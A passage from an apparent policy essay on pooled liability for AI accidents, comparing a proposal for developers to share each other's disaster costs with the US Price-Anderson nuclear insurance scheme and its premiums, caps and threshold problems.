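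Another objection is that making A pay for B's disaster is unfair. Caney rejects making today's polluters pay for earlier generations' pollution because they would then pay more than they owe, and A could make the same complaint. The best reply is probably Caney's own point about the Remainder, that the cost will otherwise fall on people who are even less responsible. Rivals may also have the least money when victims most need it. Trout expects a major AI accident to damage the whole industry's reputation, which could reduce every developer's value at once.

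### Equal premiums for nuclear reactors

American nuclear power already has a scheme in which companies pay for each other's accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act, first passed in 1957, each nuclear site must have $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident causes more damage than that, the owners of all reactors of at least 100 megawatts share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). With 95 reactors in the scheme, the insurance and the owners' payments provide about $15.5 billion, and a 5% surcharge can raise that to about $16.3 billion.

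An owner's bill therefore depends on how many large reactors it has, not on how much electricity it sells, how safely it runs them or how rich it is. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* counts 94 operating reactors in the pool and one that no longer operates, San Onofre Unit 1. A similar rule for AI would charge C even though C sells nothing. The scheme allows for ability to pay mainly by capping payments at $24.7 million per reactor each year, so the full premium would take more than six years to collect.

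Price-Anderson is much gentler on the company that causes the accident than Friedman's proposal is. Suppose each AI developer had $5 billion of insurance and owed a premium of up to $5 billion after any developer's disaster. If B caused $45 billion in damage, its insurer would pay $5 billion and the three developers would pay $15 billion in premiums. Victims would have to wait for Congress to decide what to do about the remaining $25 billion, even though B would still have $20 billion of its own money.

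Critics call the nuclear limit an unjustified subsidy for this reason. The Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. US law would limit liability for a similar accident to $47.8 billion. Supporters reply that victims get a guaranteed source of money, perhaps sooner than they would through ordinary lawsuits.

An AI version would also need a unit to count in place of reactors. If the unit were the company, A, B and C would owe the same amount. If it were each model above some level of capability, a developer with ten versions of one model might owe ten premiums for almost the same risk. Congress has dealt with a similar problem by treating some plants with several small reactors as a single reactor.

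Any cut-off would also give developers a reason to stay just below it. NuScale, a reactor company, has designed a plant with up to six 77-megawatt reactors. A full plant could produce 462 megawatts but would owe nothing after an accident elsewhere, while a single 100-megawatt reactor would owe the full premium.

There is little evidence about how well equal premiums work, because no accident has exhausted the first layer of insurance, so no reactor owner has yet had to pay for another company's accident. The largest payments so far, about $71 million, followed the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.
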